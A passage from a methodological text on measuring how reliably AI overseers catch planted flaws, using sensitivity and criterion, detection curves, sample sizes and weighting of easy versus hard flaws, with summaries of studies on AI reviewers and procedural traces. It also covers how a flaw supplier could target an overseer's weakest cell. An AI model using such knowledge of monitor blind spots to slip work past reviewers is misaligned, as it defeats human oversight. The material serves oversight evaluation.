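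The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so z(0.9) is 1.28. z(0.5) is 0, z(0.4) is −0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the overseer objects to clean and flawed work equally often. A negative c means the overseer objects more readily than one whose threshold is midway between the averages for clean and flawed work.

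Suppose two overseers each catch 90% of flaws, but one objects to 10% of clean reports and the other to 40%.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0 |
| 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | −0.51 |

If the second overseer were adjusted to object to only 10% of clean reports, its detection rate would fall to about 60%. The two overseers therefore differ greatly in ability, even though both have a 90% detection rate.

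The reverse can happen too. Here are two of the models that Ho and colleagues tested, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates:

| Model and prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 25.4% | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 2.8% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 33.6% | 1.01 | −0.08 |

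Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 caught more than twice as many weak proposals as Claude Opus 4.6, but it was no better at distinguishing weak proposals from sound ones. Under the strict prompt, Claude's rates were similar to GPT-5.4's. Most of the original difference was in how readily each model rejected proposals.

All the d′ values are low. This may be partly because the conference reviewers saw full papers, including results, and marked some down for problems that don't show in the proposals. But when machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using the same material the models had, the models approved 64.8% of those the researchers called unsound.

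The formula gives no finite d′ for a perfect detection rate, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half a catch and half a miss to the counts. An overseer who catches 50 out of 50 flaws then gets a rate of 50.5 out of 51, or 99.0%, and a z of 2.33. One who catches 500 out of 500 gets a z of 3.09. When the detection rate is near 100%, d′ therefore depends partly on how many flaws the experimenter planted.

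### More false alarms from a longer account

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used d′ and c to study whether procedural traces make AI overseers too ready to accept answers. A procedural trace lists the steps a model claims to have taken to reach its answer. The worry is that an overseer who reads "I checked every requirement" will not check the requirements again.

Five models audited 19 restaurant recommendations. Each customer had several requirements, such as a low price and good food, and the models saw the candidate restaurants and excerpts from customer reviews. In one version the recommended restaurant met every requirement, and in the other it failed exactly one. The models saw either no trace, a short trace, a detailed trace, or one that also included a claim to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant fails in the flawed version. The table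 gives the results when the review excerpts did not state which restaurant they described.

| Trace | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the double-check claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With longer traces, the overseers caught as many errors as before, nearly all of them, but false alarms rose by 21 points. The additional false alarms lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. In 98% of the catches, the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant broke, so nearly all of them would also count under a stricter rule that required this.

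The effect was concentrated in three of the five models. Qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rejection rates of two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points. Qwen was also almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one (94.4 against 94.9 out of 100), so its confidence scores wouldn't help filter out false alarms.

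To find out why overseers rejected correct answers, Chen and colleagues classified the reasons given for all 934 false alarms. When the excerpts had no labels, about 60% of the reasons were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated that complaint and, with the most elaborate trace, cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points in the three susceptible models. But their false alarms still rose as the trace grew. In many of these cases, the overseer treated the restaurant as failing a requirement when the excerpts just didn't confirm that it met it.

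Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With a detailed trace instead of none, the miss rate fell from 1.4% to 0% and the false alarm rate rose by 21 percentage points. If half the recommendations are flawed, as in this test, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm (21 ÷ 1.4). If one in ten is flawed, a miss has to be at least about 135 times as bad.

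The results don't show whether a trace can hide a subtle flaw. The excerpt that revealed the error was always on the screen, and Chen and colleagues say that errors with buried evidence would need a separate test. The stable d′ is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each row of the table is based on about 285 judgments of flawed recommendations. If the overseers catch all 285, the correction puts their detection rate at 99.8%, and with 60% false alarms d′ is about 2.7. The last two rows have roughly that value, and harder errors might have lowered it.

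### A scoring procedure

The experimenter should choose the main scoring rule before reading any reviews, since otherwise it is tempting to pick the one that gives the most interesting result. The rule needs examples for each flaw, including borderline ones. For the missing dropouts, a rule that requires the reviewer to name and locate the flaw might come with this key:

| Comment in the review | Score |
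|---|---|
| "The table covers 160 patients, but the methods section mentions 200" | Catch |
| "Only 60 of the 100 patients on the drug appear in the results" | Catch |
| "The patient numbers could be clearer" | Miss |
| "The authors should discuss how dropouts affect trials" | Miss |

Someone might reasonably score the last comment as a catch, so the key has to specify in advance whether it counts. While reading a review, the grader can also record how high the comment ranks, what mark the work received and whether the reviewer rejected it. The experimenter can then report all five results with little extra work, clearly identifying the main one.

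The person or model matching comments to flaws shouldn't be told which overseer wrote each comment. A matcher who expects a new model to do well may count a vague comment as a catch. It also helps to mix in unlabeled reviews of the clean control. The control doesn't contain the flaw, so any catch recorded there is the matcher's mistake.

If a model does the matching, people should check a sample of its decisions, including both catches and misses. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the reasons for false alarms. Two AI judges classified all 934 reasons, and two people classified 103 of them without seeing the judges' labels, the overseer's name or the experimental condition. The people agreed fairly well with the judges (kappa between 0.71 and 0.76) and better with each other (0.87).

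Small matching errors can distort the results for hard flaws. Suppose a matcher recognises 95% of real catches but also credits 5% of misses as catches. If an overseer really catches 90% of the easy flaws, the measured rate is 86%, which is close. If it really catches 10% of the hard ones, the measured rate is 14%, an overestimate of two-fifths. When the hand check gives good estimates of both error rates, the experimenter can correct for them:

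true rate = (measured rate − share of misses credited) / (share of catches recognised − share of misses credited).

For the hard flaws, this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. Comments on hard flaws are often vaguer, so the two error rates may differ between easy and hard flaws, and the hand check should cover both kinds of flaw.

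## Measuring detection at each level of subtlety

Once every response has a score, the experimenter can calculate a detection rate for each level of subtlety. Plotting these rates against subtlety gives a detection curve, which usually starts high for obvious flaws and falls as flaws get harder to see.

### Drawing the curve

Suppose an experimenter hides the dropouts in 200 trial reports, using each step of the drug-trial ladder for 40 of them. An overseer reads all 200 along with some clean reports, and a catch means rejecting a flawed report. The counts are invented.

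| Step on the ladder | Caught | Detection rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 32 of 40 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 of 40 | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 9% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + e^(k(x − m))).

P(x) is the probability that the overseer catches a flaw of subtlety x. The curve is halfway between its ceiling and its floor at m, and k sets how steeply it falls. The guessing floor, g, is the chance of a "catch" when the overseer has seen nothing wrong. The lapse rate, l, is the share of flaws the overseer misses however obvious they are, so the curve has a ceiling of 1 − l. *quickpsy*, a package for the statistical software R, fits curves of this general form.

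In the example, g is 0.05 because the overseer rejects 5% of the clean reports, and l is also 0.05. The best fit then has m at 3 and k at about 1.5. Detection falls to 90% at a subtlety of about 1.1 and to 50% at 3. These two points describe the overseer better than its average of 50% across all 200 reports, because that average would rise if the experimenter planted more flaws at step 1.

The floor, g, depends on the scoring rule. It is close to zero if the overseer has to name the flaw, and 0.5 if it has to choose the better of two answers. In that case, the curve is halfway down when the overseer is right 75% of the time. Clean reports have no level of subtlety, so the false alarm rate is the same at every level, and only the detection rate can change d′ from one level to the next.

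The ceiling matters because even a good overseer sometimes skips a line, and a single lapse can distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who looks for a faint visual signal in six blocks of about 50 trials, then blinks on the last trial of the easiest block and guesses wrongly. If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, this one mistake cuts the slope of the fitted curve almost in half, from 1.045 to 0.560, because a steep curve would imply that a miss on such an easy trial was nearly impossible. If the lapse rate is allowed to vary between 0 and 6%, the slope hardly changes.

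A test of subtle flaws should also include plenty of blatant ones, because they are needed to estimate the lapse rate. The makers of the Palamedes Toolbox, another program for fitting such curves, warn that researchers very often let the lapse rate vary without collecting data near the ceiling, so their data barely constrain it. If the overseer misses more than 10% of even the blatant flaws, its curve has no 90% point.

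The fit also assumes that the steps are evenly spaced, which the ladder doesn't guarantee. Moving from step 3 to step 4 might add much more difficulty than moving from step 1 to step 2. An experimenter who has tested the flaws on a reference panel can replace the step numbers with the panel's Rasch difficulties. Otherwise, it is safer to report the detection rate at each step and leave out the curve.

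### Cracks of known size

The practice of drawing these curves from flaws of known size comes from industrial inspection. Engineers put cracks into metal parts, mix the cracked parts with sound ones, and record which cracks the inspectors find. The resulting probability-of-detection curve rises with crack size. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook for such tests, explains that the aim is to determine the largest crack an inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can detect.

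Engineers usually summarise the curve by a90, the crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time. Because the test only estimates a90, they add a safety margin and quote a somewhat larger size, a90/95. If they repeated the whole test many times, a90/95 would be at or above the true a90 in 95% of the repeats. Flaws get harder to detect as subtlety rises, so a cautious experimenter would subtract the margin and quote a lower subtlety than the best estimate.

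The choice of 90% is a practical compromise. According to AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, part of an online handbook on designing aircraft to withstand damage, nobody is really interested in a crack that inspectors find only 90% of the time. The figures 90% and 95% became standard because higher ones would have required much larger tests.

Some engineers skip the curve and test one crack size, usually requiring an inspector to find 29 cracks out of 29. An inspector who finds 90% of such cracks has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. With one miss, the inspector needs 45 out of 46 for the same confidence. AFGROW's *POD Analysis* lists several objections to this test, including that it doesn't show how steep the curve is and that good inspectors often fail it. An inspector who finds 97.6% of such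 cracks has only an even chance of finding all 29.

The test would have the same weakness if used on an overseer. A perfect score on 29 flaws from step 1 of the ladder would support a claim of 90% detection at that step but no claim about detection at step 2.

### Why crack size works and edit size doesn't

A larger crack is generally easier to find and closer to breaking the part, so crack size can stand for both visibility and danger. The cracks inspectors are most likely to miss therefore have the furthest to grow before they do harm. An engineer can assume that the largest crack the inspection might miss is still in the part, and calculate whether the part will last until the next inspection.

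Even for metal, size is an imperfect measure of how hard a crack is to detect. According to AFGROW, detection also depends on the crack's location and orientation, the shape of the part, and the inspector's skill and attitude. A curve of detection against size averages over these factors, so the tested parts and inspectors have to resemble the real ones. The Department of Defense says it is unacceptable to test only the best inspector. It also says that inspectors shouldn't become familiar with the test parts, for much the same reason that anchor flaws should stay unpublished.

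No single scale can measure both subtlety and severity in written work, where a flaw like the missing dropouts can be both hard to see and dangerous. A steep fall in an overseer's detection curve after step 2 is alarming if the flaws at step 3 are missing dropouts, but unimportant if they are wrongly rounded ages. An experimenter who wants to know the worst flaw an overseer might miss therefore needs a separate detection curve for each level of severity.

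Grades for written flaws also have trouble meeting a basic condition that the Department of Defense sets for crack size, which is that flaws with similar measurements should produce similar inspection responses. GPT-4o's subtlety scores failed this condition because they hardly differed between its own flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which were much harder to detect. A detection curve plotted against those scores would have been in a different place for each model's flaws.

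### Three levels of error in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how well AI reviewers of scientific papers detect subtle, clear and blatant errors. They used 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints. Each set came from one day's submissions and was too recent for any of the tested models to have seen in training. They planted errors in citations, numbers and mathematics, along with "general issues" such as typos and contradictions, each at all three levels.

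Every paper therefore needed twelve errors, one for each combination of type and level. Each of its three altered copies had one error of each type, and a fourth copy had no planted errors. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

Three general models made up six of the twelve reviewing systems, because each was tested with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions. Claude Code, which can run programs and download papers, was tested with the same two prompts and counted as two more. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, uses separate modules to check the citations, numbers and mathematics. The other three were public reviewing tools. Two of these, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, have open weights, so anyone can download and run the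 model.

Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers judged 132 of these cases, all from one paper, without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the AI judges had credited a review with identifying an error it had missed.

| System | Astrophysics errors caught | Machine-learning errors caught |
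|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
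| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The first three systems in the table caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. The two open-weights reviewers caught under 5% of even the blatant ones. The order of the systems was essentially the same at every level.

The prompt mattered about as much as the model. Claude Code's detection rate on astrophysics papers was more than twice as high with the long prompt as with the short one. It also wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts to check the papers with the long prompt and none with the short one, although it had the same tools both times. A detection curve therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of tools.

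For the clean copies, Zubeldia and colleagues reported the share of each system's objections that judges found clearly false, which was under 10% for most systems. This share is harder to interpret than a false alarm rate because it also depends on how many correct objections the system makes. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9 but also reduced its total objections from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

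### What the three levels measure

The systems ranked in the same order at each level, but the levels are less consistent. The next table gives the average detection rates of all the systems except the two open-weights reviewers.

| Field and type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Astrophysics: numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
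| Astrophysics: mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| Astrophysics: general issues | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine learning: citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Machine learning: numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| Machine learning: general issues | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

In every row, the systems caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, but the detection rate for clear errors, the middle level, often didn't fall between the other two. Averaged equally across the four error types, detection on machine-learning papers was 51% for both subtle and clear errors and 67% for blatant ones. On astrophysics papers, it was 41% for subtle errors, 38% for clear ones and 56% for blatant ones. The upward trend was statistically significant in only four of the eight rows, three of them for machine learning.

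The general issues category shows most clearly what went wrong. A subtle error there might be a typo, such as "affect" for "effect", a clear one might be a mismatch between the methods and the results, and blatant ones include contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body. The scale therefore raises severity along with visibility, from a harmless slip to a false summary of the whole paper. The typo was labeled subtle because it was trivial, but Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that a typo is easier to spot than an inconsistency between methods and results, which explains the dip in detection at the middle level.

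Some of the other labels are also doubtful. One "subtle" mathematical edit starts a sum at 0 instead of 1, which makes its first term a division by zero. One "blatant" edit belongs to a category called "wrong-but-plausible formula". A "subtle" citation edit cuts "Schechter-like" from "Schechter-like parametric model", leaving the sentence vaguer but still true, so a reviewer who lets it pass has arguably made no mistake. A program checked that each edit fitted the document, but this couldn't show whether the edit had the right level or was really an error.

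A logistic curve can't follow a dip like the one for general issues, because it can only rise or only fall. Software would still fit a smooth curve to 71%, 45% and 81%, hiding the dip, which is the most useful thing in the data. Sometimes the fitted curve slopes the wrong way. For cracks, AFGROW attributes this to testing the wrong range of sizes or to an inspection process that isn't under control. For written flaws, the subtlety grades may also be wrong.

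The table also supports the warning from Zubeldia and colleagues that levels are comparable only within a type of error. On astrophysics papers, the systems caught "subtle" numerical errors more than twice as often as "blatant" citation errors. A single curve for all four types would therefore depend on how many errors of each type it included.

The citation errors were hard to catch mainly because the evidence was in another paper. Skepthical, which always retrieved the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, where the three general models with the long prompt caught 47.4% of citation errors, up from 16.7% in astrophysics.

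To find out why, the researchers had Claude sort the errors by whether someone familiar with the field could reject them without opening the cited paper. Fourteen of the 45 machine-learning errors could be rejected this way, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. If the proportions had been the same in both fields, the models would still have caught 39.6% of the machine-learning errors. So most of the gain probably came from the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. Some of it may also have come from the use of different models to plant the errors in the two fields.

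### When curves cross

A pooled score can put the wrong overseer first if one is better on easy flaws and the other on hard ones. Suppose overseers A and B have these detection rates:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Pooled: equal thirds | Pooled: 70% easy, 20% medium, 10% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 20% | 66% | 87% |
| B | 85% | 75% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

B scores higher when the test has equal shares of easy, medium and hard flaws, but A scores higher when most of the flaws are easy, even though neither overseer has changed. If the test has no medium flaws, A scores higher whenever fewer than about 32% of the flaws are hard, so an experimenter could decide which overseer scores higher by changing the mix of flaws.

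The two curves cross between medium and hard, which is more useful to know than either pooled score. Out of 1,000 flaws in the mostly easy mix, A misses 127 and B misses 205, but A misses 80 of the 100 hard ones and B misses 50. Someone who expects the hard flaws to be the dangerous ones might well prefer B, despite its lower pooled score. Using both might be better still, if B catches many of the hard flaws that A misses.

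Rankings can reverse, as they did between fabricated facts and omissions for the AI judges tested on JudgEREVA. Curves can also fail to show a real difference if the flaws are so easy to detect that every overseer scores near the ceiling. In the peer-review benchmark, the systems differed so much that they ranked in the same order at every level. Any of the three levels would have led to the same choice between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the short prompt.

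But the ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough to rely on. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in machine-learning papers, including all 15 blatant ones but only 7 of the 15 subtle ones. An editor could reasonably trust it to catch percentages that add up to 115%, but not small disagreements between the abstract and the tables.

Two systems can also have similar curves but catch different flaws. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code with the long prompt caught 91%. If their catches were unrelated, they would agree on about 75% of the errors because both rates are high. They agreed barely more often than that, so an editor who used both would have caught some errors that each would have missed alone.

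### How many flaws each level needs

A detection rate based on a few flaws can easily be wrong by 20 points. If the overseer catches a proportion p of n unrelated flaws, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At a detection rate of 60%, this gives:

| Flaws at the level | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 15 | ±25 points |
| 60 | ±12 points |
| 120 | ±9 points |
| 240 | ±6 points |

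The margin of error shrinks slowly, because halving it takes four times as many flaws. In the peer-review benchmark, each system was tested on about 60 errors at each level in each field, or 15 for each type of error. The overall rates at each level are therefore accurate to about 12 percentage points, which is enough to separate Skepthical from OpenReviewer-8B but not to rank the three strongest systems. A rate for one type of error at one level could be off by 25 points.

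The formula is unreliable for catch rates near 0% or 100%. For GPT-5.5's 15 catches out of 15, it gives a margin of zero, even though a system that catches only 82% of such errors has a 5% chance of catching 15 in a row.

To show that the curves for A and B cross, the experimenter must establish both the 14-point difference on easy flaws and the 30-point difference on hard ones. With 20 flaws at each level, the margins of error on these differences are about ±16 and ±28 points, so the test could easily miss the crossing. With 60 flaws at each level, the margins fall to about ±9 and ±16 points, and the crossing would probably show. These margins apply when the two overseers' results are independent. If both overseers see the same flaws, the experimenter can compare their results flaw by flaw and may need fewer flaws.

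Fitting a curve can take fewer flaws than measuring a separate detection rate at each level of subtlety, because each flaw helps to place the whole curve instead of one point on it. In the 1970s, engineers who inspected metal tried to calculate a separate rate for each small range of crack sizes, but they gave up because it took too many cracked parts, according to AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*. For tests that record only hits and misses, the Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flawed sites for the whole curve, and says 120 give a significantly more precise result. It also recommends at least three times as many unflawed sites, so that inspectors can't do well by guessing.

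These numbers are based on the assumption that detection rises steadily with size. With written flaws, the experimenter has to check this first, so about 60 flaws at each level is a reasonable minimum for a first test. If the detection rate falls at each successive level, later tests can fit a curve to the results and use fewer of the same flaws.

Flaws that the overseer always catches or always misses also provide little information about where the curve falls. If an overseer catches everything up to step 3 and nothing from step 4 on, the curve could fall anywhere between the two, and the software can't reliably estimate its slope. The Department of Defense recommends concentrating flaws where detection changes fastest, and notes that tests tend to contain too many large cracks because small ones are hard to make. Experimenters who ask a model for subtle errors have the same problem. A pilot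 test can show where the curve starts to fall before the experimenter writes the full set.

### Flaws that share a paper

The margins above also assume that each flaw is independent evidence, which may not be true of flaws in the same paper. An overseer might miss every flaw in one paper because it is badly written, and catch more of the flaws in another because it covers a familiar subject. The experimenter can then learn much less from sixty flaws in five papers than from sixty flaws in sixty papers.

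A common approximation for the number of independent flaws that would give the same precision is

n / (1 + (c − 1) × r),

where c is the number of flaws per paper and r is the correlation between catches in the same paper. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers, and his best system caught 71 of them. If the catches were independent, the margin of error would be ±9 points. With ten errors per paper and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 errors would be worth only about 53, and the margin would be ±12. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth 27, and the margin would be ±17.

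Zubeldia and colleagues used a bootstrap so they did not have to guess the correlation. They drew 15 papers at random from the 15 in a field, with some papers appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the detection rate. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Because each paper was included or left out with all its errors, any similarity between errors in the same paper widened the interval.

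Whether errors shared a paper made little difference overall here. The number caught varied from paper to paper only about 4% more than if each catch had been independent. For GPT-5.5 with the long prompt on astrophysics papers, the bootstrap margin was ±6.6 points, close to the 7 points from the simple formula. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was ±9.1 points. But the bootstrap can't correct for an unrepresentative set of papers. All 15 papers in each field came from a single day, and none was longer than 20 pages.

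Flaws in the same paper can also affect one another directly. A blatant error, for example, might distract the reviewer from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues could test part of this because they assigned the levels at random within each copy. Detection was 47% when the most obvious of the other three errors in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The drop from clear to blatant could be due to chance. Every altered copy had four errors, so they couldn't test whether a reviewer would behave differently with only one.

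Putting each error in its own copy would settle that, but it would take twelve altered copies per paper instead of three. Even for five papers, this would have cost about as much as the astrophysics half of the benchmark, which came to $522 in model fees. Less than a dollar of that was spent on planting the errors, and most of the rest on running the reviewers and judging their reviews. An experimenter with a limited budget can therefore add errors to the same papers cheaply, but adding papers is the better way to narrow the margins of error if catches within a paper turn out to be related.

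## Choosing the mix of easy and hard flaws

Separate detection rates for each kind of flaw describe an overseer well, but someone deciding whether to use it usually wants a single figure. Combining the rates requires weighting each kind of flaw, and the right weights depend on what the figure is for.

### Three questions and three mixes

A hospital that wants to know how many errors its overseer will miss needs a mix of planted flaws that resembles the errors in its own reports. If 70% of those errors are obvious, then obvious flaws should make up 70% of the score.

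Someone choosing between two overseers may not need to know the real mix. An overseer that catches more flaws of every kind will score higher whatever the mix. The mix affects which one scores higher only when each overseer catches more of some kind of flaw, as when their curves cross.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted equal numbers of four types of error in their peer-review benchmark, and they warn that natural errors may be distributed differently. With equal shares, Claude Code and GPT-5.5, both using the long prompt, are practically tied on astrophysics papers. But Claude Code caught more of the numerical errors (91% to 80%), while GPT-5.5 caught more of the general issues (73% to 56%). The table shows how their scores change when the shares of those two types vary and the other two stay at 25% each.

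| Share of numerical errors | Share of general issues | Claude Code | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 55.9% | 60.5% |

The underlying rates have margins of error of 8 to 16 points, so neither overseer's lead is certain. Skepthical's lead over Claude Code depends much less on the mix. If the other three types stay equally common, Claude Code overtakes it only when about 60% of all errors are numerical.

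Severity can also change which review method ranks higher. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares an AI model reviewing work in a fresh session with one reviewing it in the session that produced it. The model caught 8 percentage points more of the critical errors in a fresh session, but more of the major and minor ones in the original session. The paper gives no statistical test of these differences, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, which method is better depends on how much worse a critical error is than a major or minor one.

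An average detection rate is of little use if whoever supplies the flaws is trying to get them past the overseer, because that person can avoid the kinds it catches. The relevant figure is then the overseer's lowest detection rate for any combination of subtlety and severity.

The lowest measured detection rate tends to understate how well the overseer does in its weakest cell. Suppose an overseer catches 60% of the flaws in each of four cells, and the experimenter plants 50 in each. By chance, the lowest of the four measured rates will be about 53% on average. As when choosing hard items, the experimenter can avoid this bias by using half of the flaws to find the weakest cell and the other half to measure its detection rate. A cell's rate can also hide a worse weakness, because a cell with a 40% detection rate may contain some kind of flaw that the overseer never catches. Splitting the cell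 by type of flaw may reveal this, but each smaller cell then needs enough flaws of its own.

### Weighting the cells

To estimate how an overseer will do in real use, the experimenter multiplies the detection rate in each cell by that cell's share of real flaws, and adds up the results:

detection rate in use = Σ (w × p).

Here w is the cell's share, p is the overseer's detection rate in it, and Σ means the sum over all cells. A second version counts each flaw in proportion to c, the cost of missing it:

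cost-weighted detection rate = Σ (w × c × p) / Σ (w × c).

Suppose an overseer has the following detection rates, and missing a severe flaw does ten times as much harm as missing a minor one. The last three columns describe 1,000 flaws in real use.

| Cell | Detection rate | Flaws | Missed | Cost of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, minor | 95% | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Obvious, severe | 98% | 200 | 4 | 40 |
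| Subtle, minor | 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Subtle, severe | 40% | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 189 | 765 |

The overseer misses 189 of the 1,000 flaws, so its detection rate in use is 81%. It would score 71% on a test with equal shares of the four kinds, and 45% on a test with only subtle flaws, half minor and half severe. If someone were choosing flaws to get past it, the relevant detection rate would be 40%.

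The subtle severe flaws are only a tenth of all the flaws, but they account for 600 of the 765 units of missed cost, or 78%. The cost-weighted detection rate doesn't show this. It is 79%, almost the same as the unweighted rate, because obvious severe flaws make up more than half of the total cost and the overseer catches nearly all of them. Experimenters who report a cost-weighted rate should therefore also show which cells the missed cost comes from.

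### Should a test contain only hard flaws?

Easy flaws cost money to test and do little to distinguish a good overseer from a mediocre one when both catch nearly all of them. A test of hard flaws also stays useful for longer as overseers improve. In the example, most of the damage comes from subtle, severe flaws that the overseer misses, so the experimenter might as well concentrate on those.

But the experimenter has to test overseers to know that they catch the easy flaws. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri tested six AI judges on errors planted in the records of AI agents working with patient files. Nine of the errors were medication doses ten times too high. Given the full record, five judges caught all nine, but MedGemma 27B, the only one with special medical training, missed four. A test without such errors would not have shown the most alarming difference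 between the judges.

Easy flaws can also do more total harm than hard ones because there are more of them. Suppose an update to the overseer in the example lowers its detection rate for obvious severe flaws from 98% to 68%. It now misses 64 of the 200, for a total harm of 640, which is more than the harm from the subtle severe flaws it misses. Its score on a test with only subtle flaws would still be 45%.

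Supporters of hard tests could reasonably reply that a few easy flaws are enough to detect such a collapse, since an overseer with a true detection rate of 68% would almost certainly miss at least one flaw out of 29. The number of easy flaws to include therefore depends on how common and harmful they are and how reliably the overseer catches them.

### The test mix and the target mix

An experimenter can plant rare flaws in a higher proportion than they occur in real use, then give each one less weight in the final figure. This requires knowing both the test mix (the proportions planted) and the target mix (the proportions the final figure should represent).

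The most efficient test mix comes from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for dividing a survey among groups of people. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies it to the choice of which AI outputs people should check. For planted flaws, the number in each cell should be proportional to

w × c × √(p(1 − p)).

The last factor, the spread, measures how unpredictable the result is for a single flaw. It is largest, at 0.5, when the overseer catches half the flaws in the cell, and zero when the overseer catches all or none. For a detection rate without cost weights, c is 1 in every cell.

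In the example, the rule puts half of the planted flaws in the subtle, severe cell, although only a tenth of real flaws belong there. The table compares three ways to divide 200 flaws. The margins of error assume that the flaws are unrelated and the target mix is known.

| | In proportion to real use | Equal numbers | Share × cost × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, minor | 100 | 50 | 22 |
| Obvious, severe | 40 | 50 | 57 |
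| Subtle, minor | 40 | 50 | 21 |
| Subtle, severe | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of planted flaws caught | 81% | 71% | 64% |
| Margin for the cost-weighted rate | ±6.3 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| Margin for the unweighted rate | ±4.4 points | ±4.4 points | ±6.4 points |

The 64% in the last column isn't the answer to any of the three questions. To get the rate in real use, the experimenter weights each flaw by its cell's target share divided by that cell's test share. An obvious minor flaw counts about 4.5 times (50% ÷ 11%), and a subtle severe one counts 0.2 times (10% ÷ 50%). The weighted rate is 81%, whichever column the experimenter started with.

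The last two rows show that a division that suits one question can be poor for another. Planting equal numbers of flaws in each cell is a reasonable compromise here, and it also gives a usable rate for the weakest cell.

Neyman's rule depends on the detection rates that the test is meant to measure, so the experimenter has to guess them first, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the experimenter assumes that the overseer catches every obvious severe flaw, and so plants only two of them and spreads the other 198 flaws over the remaining cells. If the true rate is 98%, the margin of error for the cost-weighted rate grows from ±3.7 points to about ±11. The experimenter probably won't notice the mistake, because the overseer has a 96% chance of catching both of the obvious severe flaws.

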